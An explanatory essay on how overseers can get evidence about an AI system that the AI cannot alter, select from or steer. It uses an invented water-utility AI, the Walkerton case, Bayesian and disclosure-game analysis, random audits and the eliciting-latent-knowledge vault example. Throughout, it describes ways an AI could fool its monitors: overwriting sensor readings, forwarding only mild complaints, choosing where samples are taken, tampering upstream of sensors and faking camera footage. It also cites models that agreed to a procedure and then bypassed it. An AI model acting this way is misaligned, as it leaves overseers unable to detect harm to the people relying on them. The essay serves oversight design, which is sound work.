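# Independent evidence channels for overseers whose data passes through the AI

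## How an overseer's evidence comes to pass through the AI

Overseeing an AI system means checking what it does and correcting it when it goes wrong. The overseer may be a safety team at the company that built the system, a government regulator, or the board of a hospital or utility that uses it. Overseers need evidence about the system and about the part of the world it acts on. For a long time, most of that evidence came from people and instruments outside the automated system. This is changing because organisations now give AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, much of the work of collecting, sorting and writing up information. An overseer may then have to judge an agent by records that the same agent gathered or summarised.

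Auditors and public-health officers have always had to judge companies partly from the companies' own records. But a human clerk usually handled only one stage of the paperwork, while a single AI system can read the instrument, keep the log, pick out what matters and write the report.

An *evidence channel* is a route that information about some fact takes from the first measurement to the overseer. *Curation* means choosing what to measure, record, show, summarise or leave out along that route. Curation can be honest, and every board needs it, because nobody can read every number a city's sensors produce.

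### A contaminated district

Take an invented city in which an AI runs the drinking-water supply. The AI reads the sensors in the pipes, schedules the samples that a laboratory tests for bacteria, sorts residents' complaints and writes a weekly report to the utility's board. One week a main cracks under the Harbour district and sewage seeps in. The water there is now unsafe to drink. There are five points at which the AI can shape whether the board finds out. (The figures are as invented as the city.)

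The AI first shapes the evidence when it decides what to measure. Pipe sensors track chlorine and pressure, but only laboratory tests of water samples detect bacteria. Over some months, the AI has moved most sampling to districts near the laboratory, where a courier can fill more bottles in an hour, and the Harbour now gets one sample a fortnight. If the main cracks the day after a sample, the next sample is thirteen days away. Nobody can later recover the missing result from the files, because the only evidence is in the water and in the people who drink it.

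Suppose the sewage uses up the disinfectant, and the reading from a chlorine sensor in the Harbour drops almost to zero. The AI treats implausible readings as instrument faults and replaces each with the last plausible value, so the log shows a flat, normal line. The true reading is lost unless the sensor keeps its own record.

The utility also gets 400 complaints from residents that week, including 31 from Harbour households reporting a bad smell or stomach illness. Here the AI influences the evidence by choosing which complaints to forward. It sends the ten with the highest "service impact", a score that counts customers without running water, and all ten are about a burst pipe across town. The other complaints stay in the database, where a board member could find them if they had a reason to look.

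A summary can hide a problem in one district even if the log is accurate. Suppose the city's sensors took 2,500 readings that week and 20 were outside the safe limits. The AI correctly writes that 99.2 per cent of readings were within limits. But all 20 bad readings came from the Harbour, which supplied only 50 readings, so 60 per cent of that district's readings were within limits.

Finally, the AI interprets the data. It might report the 60 per cent figure correctly but add that the readings are consistent with routine flushing of the pipes and should clear by Monday, which gives the board a reason not to act.

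The further back along this route a check reaches, the more problems it can catch. A board member who recomputes the averages from the log will catch a misleading summary, but not an overwritten reading or a sample that nobody took. Checks near the end of the route also tend to be cheaper, so an overseer short of money will gradually come to rely on them. Rereading a table takes an afternoon, while sending someone to the Harbour with sterile bottles takes staff and a laboratory contract.

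### Error, omission and falsification

A misleading record can come from honest error, omission or falsification, and a check that works well against one may not work against another.

Honest error is a mistake in measuring, copying or judging. Repeating the work with a second instrument, after recalibration, or with another reader catches much of it. Omission leaves out something the overseer needed while every remaining statement is true, so verifying those statements won't reveal it. A list, drawn up in advance, of what the report must contain can reveal it, as can an inspection of the underlying records by someone who chooses where to look. Falsification puts something untrue into the record. A completeness check won't detect a false entry, so the overseer needs to compare it with something the falsifier could not reach, such as a duplicate sample held elsewhere.

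All of these turned up together, with no AI involved, in Walkerton, Ontario, in May 2000, when bacteria got into the town's water supply. Seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill. According to the Walkerton Inquiry's *Summary of the Report*, the utility's operators had for years used too little chlorine, failed to check daily how much remained in the water, made false entries in the operating records and misstated where they had collected samples for bacterial testing. A laboratory can test a mislabeled sample correctly and still produce a misleading result, because the water didn't come from the recorded location.

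The Walkerton Inquiry's *The Role of the Public Utilities Commission Operators* recounts that on 13 and 14 May the foreman went to Well 5, did not measure the chlorine, and made false entries in the daily sheet. The Inquiry thought that daily measurement at that well would very likely have made the outbreak substantially smaller. On 17 May the general manager received adverse test results. When the regional health unit asked him about the water two days later, he said it was fine and didn't mention the results or the well that had been running for days without chlorination. He gave the same assurance the next day. The Inquiry found, however, that he probably did not grasp how serious the health risks were.

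The town had evidence that never passed through the utility. The Walkerton Inquiry found that by 18 May the hospital had admitted two children with bloody diarrhoea and about 20 pupils were absent from school. The health unit issued a boil-water advisory on 21 May, four days after the adverse results had reached the manager.

The commissioners who supervised the utility are the nearest real counterpart to the invented board. They had earlier received an inspection report that listed serious faults, including too few samples. The Walkerton Inquiry found that they accepted the manager's word that he would fix the problems and never followed up. The outside check had worked, but the commissioners then relied on the manager to tell them the problems were fixed.

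It is often unclear whether an AI has anything that could be called intent. The overwritten chlorine reading in the Harbour might come from a crude rule an engineer wrote years ago, or from training that rewarded the system for clean logs. An overseer can choose a check without determining what, if anything, the system was aiming at, but needs to consider whether the distortion would change once the check was in place. A crude rule will keep overwriting the same readings, while a system that has learned to produce good-looking records may learn to produce them for the new check too.

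### How much of the route AI agents already cover

Water utilities are at an early stage of using AI agents, and most public evidence comes from sellers. In an October 2026 statement in Water Online, *Agentic AI Takes The Next Step In Addressing The Water Sector's Challenges*, the software supplier Xylem Vue names "regulatory auditability" as one of three areas where agents are starting to be useful. It also mentions a software layer that controls a model's access to a utility's operational systems. The SWAN Americas Alliance, an industry group, plans to publish guidance in January 2027 on where agents have worked in the sector and where utilities should avoid them, according to Water Online's *SWAN Agentic AI Guidebook*. Neither source shows that any real city has handed over as much to AI as the invented one.

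Companies that build AI have gone much further. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours to the day. Agents' output grew between January and August in every category of work, from deciding what to pursue through building and running experiments to analysing them and communicating the findings. Technical help and the monitoring of training runs grew notably, while high-level planning remained a minimal share. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Their position is something like the board's, because agents do a growing part of the work that informs their decisions.

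People have also come to use some human channels less over the same period. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. OpenAI presents this as relief from a bottleneck, which it probably is, but it may also mean that fewer people hear about faults directly from a colleague.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covers how often the agents succeed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents finished an estimated 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign, so the rise may not be due only to greater ability. The estimate for monitoring training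 runs was 79 per cent, which is high enough to make delegation attractive but means that agents did not successfully complete about one monitoring task in five without help. A single success rate also does not separate missed faults from false alarms, a distinction that matters a great deal to an overseer.

Figures like these can also pass through an AI. For the success rates in its September publication, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and excluded sessions whose outcome was uncertain. The human reader therefore sees an AI's judgement of AI work, limited to the cases an AI could classify, although this is a reasonable way to measure work on such a scale.

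Much the same has happened with transcripts, the stored records of an agent's reasoning, actions and results. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a system in which one of OpenAI's models reviews coding agents' sessions after they end and sends suspicious ones to people, so the human reviewers see what the model has selected. Outside investigators also rely on AI to read transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. Having people read every transcript is not a realistic remedy.

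### Who controls the channel

An *independent channel* is one that the overseen AI cannot alter, select from or steer, though the channel may use other AI. The overseen AI alters a channel when it changes the readings, as the water system did with the chlorine log. It selects from a channel when it decides which readings reach the overseer. Steering is easier to overlook because the AI leaves the readings alone and influences where or when someone takes them, for instance by flushing the Harbour's pipes the night before an inspector's visit.

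The definition depends on what the AI controls, so an automated check can be independent when a human review is not. Suppose the board hires a laboratory that picks Harbour addresses at random, sends its own courier to collect the samples and has another supplier's AI model count the bacterial colonies, with no person looking at the plates. This is an independent channel if the water AI has no access to the address list, the bottles or the counting software. Now suppose the board employs an experienced engineer to study and sign the weekly report. The engineer is conscientious and may have better judgment than the colony-counting model, but knows only what the AI has put in the report. The engineer may catch a muddled interpretation or an arithmetic error, but adds no separate evidence about the Harbour.

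A channel that is independent in this sense can still be inaccurate. The laboratory might be careless, or its colony counter poorly trained. If the counter and the water AI were built on the same underlying model, they might make the same mistakes even if neither influenced the other. A channel can also be independent for one question and not for another. The laboratory's result is good evidence about bacteria at the addresses it visited, but if the water AI supplied the list of addresses, the result is weak evidence about the city as a whole, however well the board protects every other link in the channel.

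### Sentinels and bioindicators

A *sentinel* is an organism or device that someone places or watches because it shows a hazard before, or more clearly than, the people at risk. For example, coal miners carried canaries underground from the end of the nineteenth century to detect carbon monoxide, which has no colour or smell. A small bird breathes fast and takes the gas up quickly, so it can sway or drop from its perch while the miners are still able to walk out. Experimenters have since measured how much warning this gives. Veterinary services similarly use chickens to detect St. Louis encephalitis and crows to detect West Nile virus. According to *Sentinel surveillance systems with special focus on vector-borne diseases* (Racloz, Griot and Stärk, 2006), a sentinel species must at least be susceptible to the disease and produce a measurable response, preferably one that is easier to detect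 than in other susceptible species.

A *bioindicator* is a living thing whose presence, condition or chemical content reveals the state of its environment. Lichens, which are partnerships between a fungus and an alga or bacterium, have no roots and absorb water and nutrients from rain and air, along with any pollutants. Many species disappear where the air contains a lot of sulphur dioxide, so a botanist can map pollution by noting which lichens grow on which trees. The categories overlap, but a canary gives an alarm within minutes, while lichens reflect conditions over years. Both interest an overseer because they respond to the hazard itself and not to a report of it. Carbon monoxide still acts on the canary's blood, and sulphur dioxide still harms the lichens, if someone alters the gas log or the air-quality database.

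A channel that starts with an organism also depends on whoever chooses the organism, places it and examines it. Racloz and colleagues describe a study of parasite control on New Zealand deer farms in which the research group picked the individual animals at random to avoid bias by the farmers. In a study of a livestock virus in Colorado, by contrast, the owners chose which horses to test. Deciding where to put the animals is harder. Racloz and colleagues argue that an early-warning herd belongs where the disease is most likely to enter, because a system that misses the first incursion is ineffective. If the invented city wanted to keep fish or mussels in tanks fed from its mains, it would need to know which districts were most at risk, and the obvious source would be the AI's own risk map. The board would do better to choose the sites from pipe records that predate the AI, or to draw some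 of them by lot.

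## What probability and game theory say about evidence chosen by an interested party

An alarm is worth something to the board only if it sounds more often when the water is contaminated than when it is clean. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts a number on this. It is easiest to use with odds, where a probability of 1 per cent becomes odds of 1 to 99. The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is how much more probable it is if a problem exists than if it does not, and the rule is a single multiplication:

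odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

### Alarms, silence and reassurance

Suppose sewage gets into the Harbour's water in 1 per cent of weeks, and the board hires an outside laboratory. The laboratory's *sensitivity*, the share of contaminated weeks it flags, is 60 per cent. Its *false-alarm rate*, the share of clean weeks it flags, is 2 per cent. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 60/2, or 30. It raises the odds of contamination from 1:99 to 30:99, a probability of about 23 per cent.

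The figure is lower than many people expect, and counting weeks shows why. The water is contaminated in 100 of every 10,000 weeks, and the laboratory flags 60 of those. It also flags 2 per cent of the 9,900 clean weeks, which is 198, so only 60 of the 258 alarms are real.

If a second, equally good laboratory also raises an alarm, the odds rise by another factor of 30, to 900:99, a probability of about 90 per cent. This assumes that the laboratories err independently, meaning that in a clean week a false alarm at one does not make a false alarm at the other more likely, and likewise for misses in a contaminated week.

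Silence from one laboratory has a likelihood ratio of 40/98, or about 0.41, and lowers the probability of a problem from 1 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. The reassurance is modest because the laboratory misses 40 per cent of problems.

Suppose the AI's weekly report reads "all is well" whatever the state of the water. The report is equally probable in clean and contaminated weeks, so its ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such a signal neutral and shows that it leaves every starting belief unchanged. A year of these reports should leave the board exactly as worried as it was in January, because 1 multiplied by itself 52 times is still 1. A slightly more candid AI, which writes "all is well" in 99 per cent of clean weeks and 95 per cent of contaminated ones, would lower the probability of contamination only from 1 per cent to 0.96 per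 cent.

To work out these ratios, the board needs to know what the AI would have written in a week when the water was contaminated. It can't learn that by reading the reports more closely. It needs some weeks in which it knows from another source that the water was contaminated.

### The limit on what a report can add

A theorem called the *data-processing inequality* sets a ceiling on how much any report can contain. It uses *mutual information*, written I(X;Y), which measures how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X on average. Let X be the state of the water, Y everything the AI has received, and Z the AI's report. If the report depends on the water only through the AI's inputs, then

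I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

A report made only from the AI's inputs cannot contain more information about the world than those inputs did. Cover and Thomas prove this in their textbook *Elements of Information Theory* for any processing, deterministic or random, so the limit also applies to a more capable AI.

The proof is short, and Xie, in *Lecture 4*, of an information theory course at Duke University, sets it out in two lines. The information that Y and Z together hold about X splits up in two ways:

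I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

Here I(X;Y|Z) is the information Y adds about X for someone who already knows Z. The last term is zero because someone who has all the AI's inputs learns nothing more about the water from a report built on them. I(X;Y|Z) can't be negative, so I(X;Z) can't exceed I(X;Y).

The two sides are equal when the report leaves out nothing relevant. For example, someone testing whether a coin is biased can discard the list of tosses and keep only the number of heads. The AI's city-wide figure of 99.2 per cent, however, loses relevant information because it omits the district each reading came from.

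Summaries are still useful despite this inequality, which concerns what a reader with unlimited time and skill could extract. A board member with one free evening will learn more from a good summary than from 2,500 raw readings. But the inequality does mean that a second AI reading only the first AI's report can't restore what the first left out.

The inequality sets only an upper limit on how much a report can reveal. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion from it than it supports. Shin told six models, now old ones such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, to open files one at a time, then compared their replies with a log of their actions written by the surrounding software. Under the default wording, the models ignored the procedure in all 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to it in all ten of its sessions and bypassed it every time. Nine people who read only the models'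 text correctly identified none of 15 compliant sessions. Shin concludes that no reader, human or AI, could ever tell from the text whether a model had complied. But a model's text can depend on what the model did, and the inequality allows it to be quite revealing. Whether it is revealing has to be tested, and the score of zero out of 15 doesn't settle the question, because a reader who called every session non-compliant would have scored the same. The experiment does show the value of a log that the model doesn't write.

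To get past the ceiling, an overseer needs evidence from the world that bypasses the AI's inputs, such as evidence from a *holdout sensor*, whose readings the overseer keeps from the AI and from its training. This evidence can help even if it is uninformative by itself. In Cover and Thomas's example of two fair coins, knowing how the second coin landed doesn't help predict the first, but it gives someone who knows the total number of heads half a bit of information about the first on average. Similarly, the board can learn little about whether the main is leaking from Harbour households' water use alone, but it can calculate the leak by subtracting that use from the volume the AI recorded pumping into the district. To hide the leak by adjusting the pumping figure, the AI would have to guess the household meter readings.

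### Channels that fail together

A *common-cause failure* is one fault that disables several supposedly separate channels at once. If even a fairly small share of failures have common causes, a second channel loses most of its benefit.

Take two channels that each miss 10 per cent of real problems. If they are independent, the second misses a tenth of what the first missed, and both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. Now let a fifth of each channel's misses come from one shared cause, perhaps a bad batch of growth plates that both laboratories bought. The shared cause blinds both of them to 0.2 × 10 per cent of problems, which is 2 per cent. Each laboratory's own faults account for the remaining 8 per cent, and these coincide in 0.08 × 0.08 of cases, or 0.64 per cent. Together the laboratories miss about 2.6 per cent. (A stricter calculation, in which separate faults matter only when the shared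 one is absent, gives 2.65.) For a miss rate p and a shared fraction β, the two channels both miss approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term does not shrink as the board adds channels:

| Channels | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a fifth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

A third laboratory therefore lowers the joint miss rate from 2.64 to 2.05 per cent. Keeping two laboratories and halving the shared fraction would lower it to 1.8 per cent. The board would do better to make one laboratory change its supplier than to hire a third that uses the same plates.

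Shared causes of false alarms also make a double alarm weaker evidence. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a fifth of the laboratories' false alarms have a shared cause, such as harmless bacteria stirred up by routine flushing. Both laboratories will then raise a false alarm in about 0.43 per cent of clean weeks, compared with 0.04 per cent if all their false alarms were independent. If their detections of real problems are still independent, the likelihood ratio of a double alarm falls from 900 to about 85, and the probability of contamination after a double alarm falls from 90 per cent to 46 per cent.

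All these figures depend on the assumption that the shared cause is an accident, equally likely in good and bad weeks. But an AI that can reach both channels may itself be the shared cause, and it may interfere only in weeks when there is something to hide. An estimate of β from ordinary weeks would then not apply to those weeks.

### A prosecutor who chooses the tests

An interested party that cannot falsify anything can still choose how often a test errs and in which direction. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) work out how much the party gains from this. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but must by law report the outcome fully and honestly.

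With no investigation, the judge acquits everybody, since innocence is more likely than guilt. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict 30 per cent of defendants. Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best investigation points to guilt for all 30 guilty ones and for 30 of the 70 innocent. A judge who sees such a result knows that the defendant is as likely to be guilty as not. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when she is indifferent, but a slightly more accurate investigation would make her prefer to convict. She convicts 60 per cent of defendants, though she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty, understands what the prosecutor is doing, and has seen no false evidence.

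The investigation doesn't make the judge's verdicts any more accurate. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about 70 defendants in 100. With the investigation, she correctly convicts 30 guilty defendants and correctly acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is again right about 70.

The only constraint Bayes' rule puts on the prosecutor is that the judge's possible beliefs after the investigation must average out to her belief before it. Here, 60 per cent of the time she thinks guilt is 50 per cent likely, and 40 per cent of the time she is sure of innocence, which averages to her original 30 per cent belief in guilt.

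In the water board example, the AI's best choice of evidence depends on how worried the board already is. At a 1 per cent risk, the board leaves the system alone, so an AI that prefers this outcome does best by providing no information. Now suppose the outside laboratory's alarm has raised the probability to 23 per cent, and the AI gets to choose the follow-up test. Its best choice is a test that never raises an alarm over clean water and is just sensitive enough for a clear result to satisfy the board. If the board issues a boil-water notice whenever the risk is above 5 per cent, the AI can choose a test that misses about 17 per cent of contaminated weeks. If the board tolerates a risk of 20 per cent, the test can miss more than 80 per cent. The AI therefore has to choose a better test when the board demands stronger reassurance. In either case, it can use entirely honest samples and still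 miss contamination by picking streets where sewage seldom shows up.

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, extend this to many facts at once. In their model, a human tries to guess as many yes-or-no facts correctly as possible, while the AI, which sees them all, wants the human to guess "yes" as often as possible. If the facts are independent, the human does no better on average than by ignoring the AI, because the AI can treat each fact as the prosecutor treated each defendant. If the facts are correlated, the AI can't always slant its report on one without revealing something about another, so the human may gain. But Yachbes and Tardos prove that the AI's reports can remove at most half of the errors the human would have made without them. They also found a set of six facts for which the reports raise the human's score by about a quarter, in the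 ratio 31 to 39.

Some assumptions in these models favor the overseer. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can't distort or conceal a result once it is known, and that the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. A board often has neither advantage. If it doesn't know how the AI picked the streets, it can't make the judge's correction. The assumption that the AI has a fixed aim and pursues it perfectly works against the overseer. Researchers have begun to put language models into the game. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) includes a prompt telling one model to act as the prosecutor and reveal evidence strategically to another. That can test how well a model persuades when told to, but not whether it would adopt the prosecutor's aim unasked.

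### When silence counts against the sender

The prosecutor gained by deciding what evidence would exist. If the evidence already exists, a suspicious reader who knows this may be able to get all of it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. The seller knows how many are in each box and may be vague about it, but may not lie. A seller with 100 apples will say so. Buyers can then infer that anyone who doesn't has at most 99, so a seller with 99 also gains by saying so, and the same reasoning applies to each lower number. A buyer who hears "at least six" concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven, and a buyer who hears nothing concludes that the box is empty.

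Milgrom proves a case of what economists call *unravelling*. A salesman holds any number of facts about a product and may conceal them but not misstate them. If the buyer draws sensible conclusions from each report and acts on them, the salesman ends up disclosing everything relevant to the purchase.

The board could try the same approach by announcing that it will treat any district missing from the weekly report as contaminated. An AI that wanted to avoid boil-water notices would then have a reason to report every clean district, so an omission would indicate contamination.

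Grossman and Milgrom require that buyers be able to check the seller's statements afterwards at negligible cost, which rules out lying. Buyers must also know that the seller has the information, and giving and understanding it must cost almost nothing. Milgrom adds that the buyer must be able to verify, in effect, the statement "I have reported everything I know".

An AI's overseer may meet none of these conditions. An AI that overwrites chlorine readings is not limited to true reports, and the board may have no easy way to check them. The board may also be unsure what the AI knows. The AI set the Harbour's sampling schedule, which provides one bacterial sample a fortnight, so in half of all weeks it has no result to report. Suppose it reports every clean result and withholds every bad one. The board then hears nothing in all contaminated weeks and in half of the clean ones. Silence therefore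 has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability of contamination from 1 per cent to just under 2 per cent, which is hardly enough to act on. If the AI sampled the Harbour every week and the board knew it, the same silence would prove contamination.

The cost of disclosure is probably a smaller obstacle, at least on the AI's side. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a theoretical paper about company managers, shows that full disclosure can survive as long as the cost of disclosing never exceeds the value investors would put on a company with the worst possible news. An AI can produce text for almost nothing. The difficulty is more often on the reader's side. In Grossman's example, a doctor who wanted to explain a contribution to the study of ulcers might have to take the patient through four years of medical school. The doctor could more quickly say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the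 world", but the patient can't check that. Much of what an AI could tell its overseers about a complicated system is likely either to require long explanation or to be short but impossible for them to check.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k facts out of N. The salesman shows the k most favourable, and a rational buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one shown. A board that sees ten complaints out of 400 is in a similar position. If the AI forwards the ten mildest, the board can infer that the other 390 are at least as serious, but not that 31 of them come from one district and mention stomach illness.

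Real readers are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game in which those who held the information disclosed favourable results and withheld unfavourable ones. Many readers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been shown, unless they got repeated feedback. A board whose water is contaminated in 1 per cent of weeks would get that feedback about once every two years, and only if it found out about the contamination. A board that treated every gap in the data as contamination would issue notices for every broken sensor and late courier, and would probably soon stop.

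Even an overseer who met all the conditions would get only the evidence that exists. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor discloses every result and still gets more convictions by choosing which tests to run. A rule requiring the AI to hand over every record would therefore not cover the samples it decided not to take.

Adding an independent channel may make the AI more or less forthcoming. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that better evidence from elsewhere tends to make a sender reveal more when the sender loses something by hiding or falsifying information. When the sender instead loses something by disclosing it, the sender may rely on the other source to inform the reader, who can end up worse off than without that source. An overseer who adds a channel should therefore also make disclosure easy and deter concealment,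 for instance by penalising the developer for gaps that the new channel exposes.

### How many random checks are enough

The board can also look at some of the records itself, and choose them at random so that the AI can't predict which. Let a fraction f of the records be faulty. A single random check misses the fault with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all miss with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one faulty record is therefore

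1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For a 95 per cent chance of finding a fault that affects 2 per cent of records, the board needs 0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05. This gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3, so it needs 149 checks. That is enough whether the archive holds ten thousand records or ten million, and a small archive needs slightly fewer. Election officials use a more refined version of this reasoning in risk-limiting audits, where they compare randomly drawn paper ballots with the reported count.

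Finding a rare fault this way takes many checks, roughly 3/f, where f is the fraction of records with the fault. A fault in 0.2 per cent of records takes about 1,500 checks. If one record in 10,000 is bad, 149 checks have a 1.5 per cent chance of including it. Random checks are therefore useful for detecting repeated behaviour but are a poor defence against a single disastrous act.

Knowing where to look greatly reduces the number of checks needed. In the invented city, 20 of the week's 2,500 readings were outside the safe limits, and by the formula it takes 373 checks across the whole city for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. All 20 were among the Harbour's 50 readings, so six checks there would give the same chance. The board doesn't know in advance that the Harbour is the problem, but it can draw six readings from every district.

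The formula holds only if a checker who picks a faulty record always recognises the fault. If the checker recognises it only 60 per cent of the time, f becomes 0.6 × f. The same 149 checks then have an 83 per cent chance of finding a fault, and it takes 249 checks to bring that back to 95 per cent. Extra checks can make up for the checker's lapses in this way if the lapses are independent. If there is instead a 40 per cent chance that the checker doesn't know how to recognise this kind of fault, the board's chance of finding it cannot exceed 60 per cent, however many records the checker reads. And if the AI has already replaced the bad readings with plausible ones, every check of the log will pass.

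Checks can also raise false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, 149 checks of good records will produce about three alarms on average, with a 95 per cent chance of at least one. The chance of finding the real fault is also 95 per cent, so a lone alarm from such a batch is very weak evidence until someone checks it against the original sample or sensor.

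## Alignment theory on sensors that an AI can tamper with

Comparing a log with the original sensor helps only if the sensor still responds to the hazard. An AI that runs a water supply could defeat this check without altering any record, for example by adding chlorine a metre upstream of the Harbour's sensor. The sensor would correctly measure the water flowing past it and the log would be accurate, but the rest of the district would still be drinking water contaminated with sewage.

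Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to get AI systems to do what their developers intend, have studied a deliberately extreme version of this possibility. They ask what an overseer could still find out if the AI understood the sensors far better than the overseer did and could tamper with them.

### The vault and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors, locks and other machinery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery. The AI consists mainly of a *predictor* and a *planner*. The predictor takes the camera's footage and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera would show if the vault carried them out. The planner searches through many sequences for one whose forecast footage people would rate highly.

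Many of these plans are too complicated for the owner to follow, so the owner has to judge them by the footage. The footage looks equally good whether the diamond is on its pedestal, a thief has swapped it for glass, or the camera is playing an old recording. The planner may therefore choose a plan that tampers with the camera, even without any wish to deceive, because it picks the plan with the best score and faking the picture may be easier than stopping the thief.

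The predictor could hardly forecast the footage from a camera that is playing a recording unless its calculations somehow reflected the recording. In this sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering, though the camera doesn't show it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report such knowledge.

An obvious approach is to add a part that answers questions, the *reporter*, and train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. A reporter could get all of these right in two ways. It could be a *direct translator*, which converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms, or a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would conclude from the footage. Both give the same answers in training, because the person is right in those cases. When the camera shows a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond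 is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is on the pedestal. Mistakes in the training labels make the problem worse, because a human simulator reproduces them and so scores better than a direct translator.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had posed the problem, offered prizes for training methods that would favour the direct translator. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples to the main families of proposals. One family considers a series of thefts in which the thief puts a screen in front of the camera faster each time, until the screen goes up between two frames. The events in the room barely differ from one attempt to the next, so an honest reporter's answers should barely differ either. A human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe" at the first attempt that the camera misses, and training could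 penalise such jumps. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the sentences but greatly changes the world they describe, so the answers of an honest reporter reading them would jump too.

### Why more cameras do not settle the matter

Christiano and colleagues think installing many independent sensors is sensible, but they don't want to rely on them. The sensors might defeat a particular AI, but that would be "at best an empirical contingency" and might stop being true as systems became more capable. They also think that needing more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI would put the owner in a dangerous and unstable position.

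Camera footage can look right without showing what is really there. The images in the database might not come from the camera, the camera's light detectors might have failed, or the camera might be pointing at a moving picture. A second camera helps if the first one breaks, but a good counterfeit looks real on every camera. This is a common-cause failure that the planner can choose to create. The owner could send a person to look, as a very different kind of sensor, but in the worst case that Christiano and colleagues consider, the AI incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspector's report.

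For one kind of physical tampering, there is an exact answer to when extra sensors help. Song, Rolandi and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction*, study landowners who earn money for the carbon stored in their soil. Models that estimate carbon from the light a soil reflects mostly give higher figures when the soil is dry, so a landowner can earn more by drying the site first. Let θ be the true carbon content, s the amount of drying, and αᵢ the sensitivity of model i to drying. The model's estimate is

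Yᵢ = θ + αᵢs + random error

Take two models with sensitivities of 1 and 3, a site with 20 grams of carbon per kilogram of soil, and drying of 2 units. Ignoring random error, the estimates are 22 and 26. The gap of 4 is twice the amount of drying, so a buyer who knows the sensitivities can work out that s is 2 and θ is 20. If both models had a sensitivity of 3, both would give 26, exactly as they would for an untouched site with 26 grams. So would a hundred more models of the same kind. Song and colleagues prove that a payment rule based only on the reports can identify and deter the drying if, and only if, the sensors respond to it by different amounts. (The theorem covers rules under which an honest landowner never loses by having more carbon.)

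They also tested this on 37,280 measurements of European soils, using eight models. Under a calibrated change in moisture, methods that ignored possible drying credited up to 57 per cent too much carbon, while estimating carbon and drying together gave nearly unbiased results. However, the joint method detected the drying only modestly well, and they had no paired wet and dry measurements of the same soil to validate it.

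The theorem implies that a second chlorine sensor beside the first adds almost nothing if the AI is dosing the pipe upstream. A sensor two streets away would be more useful because it would respond differently. But the water board would need to know how its sensors respond to each intervention open to the AI, and an AI with many options would look for one that moves all the readings together. Song and colleagues also exclude from their analysis anyone who can alter individual reports at will.

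### Sensors that do not affect the planner's score

A holdout sensor gives the planner no reason to fake it. Suppose the vault's owner puts a scale under the pedestal. In this version of the idea, the predictor learns to forecast the weight as well as the footage, but the planner's score depends only on the footage. The planner looks for the plan A with the highest value of

E[u(footage) | do(A)]

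Here u is the rating that people would give the footage, do(A) means that the vault carries out the plan, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The formula doesn't include the weight, so a plan that fools only the camera scores the same as one that fools both the camera and the scale.

Indifference is weak protection, since the planner could still happen to choose the more thorough plan. But faking the weight will usually make the plan less likely to fool the camera. If a glass copy has a 98 per cent chance of fooling the camera, and matching its weight to the diamond's reduces this to 97 per cent, the planner will leave the weight wrong. The owner can then compare the camera and weight forecasts, see a diamond that weighs too little, and reject the plan before the vault carries it out. This check doesn't require the AI to answer any question honestly.

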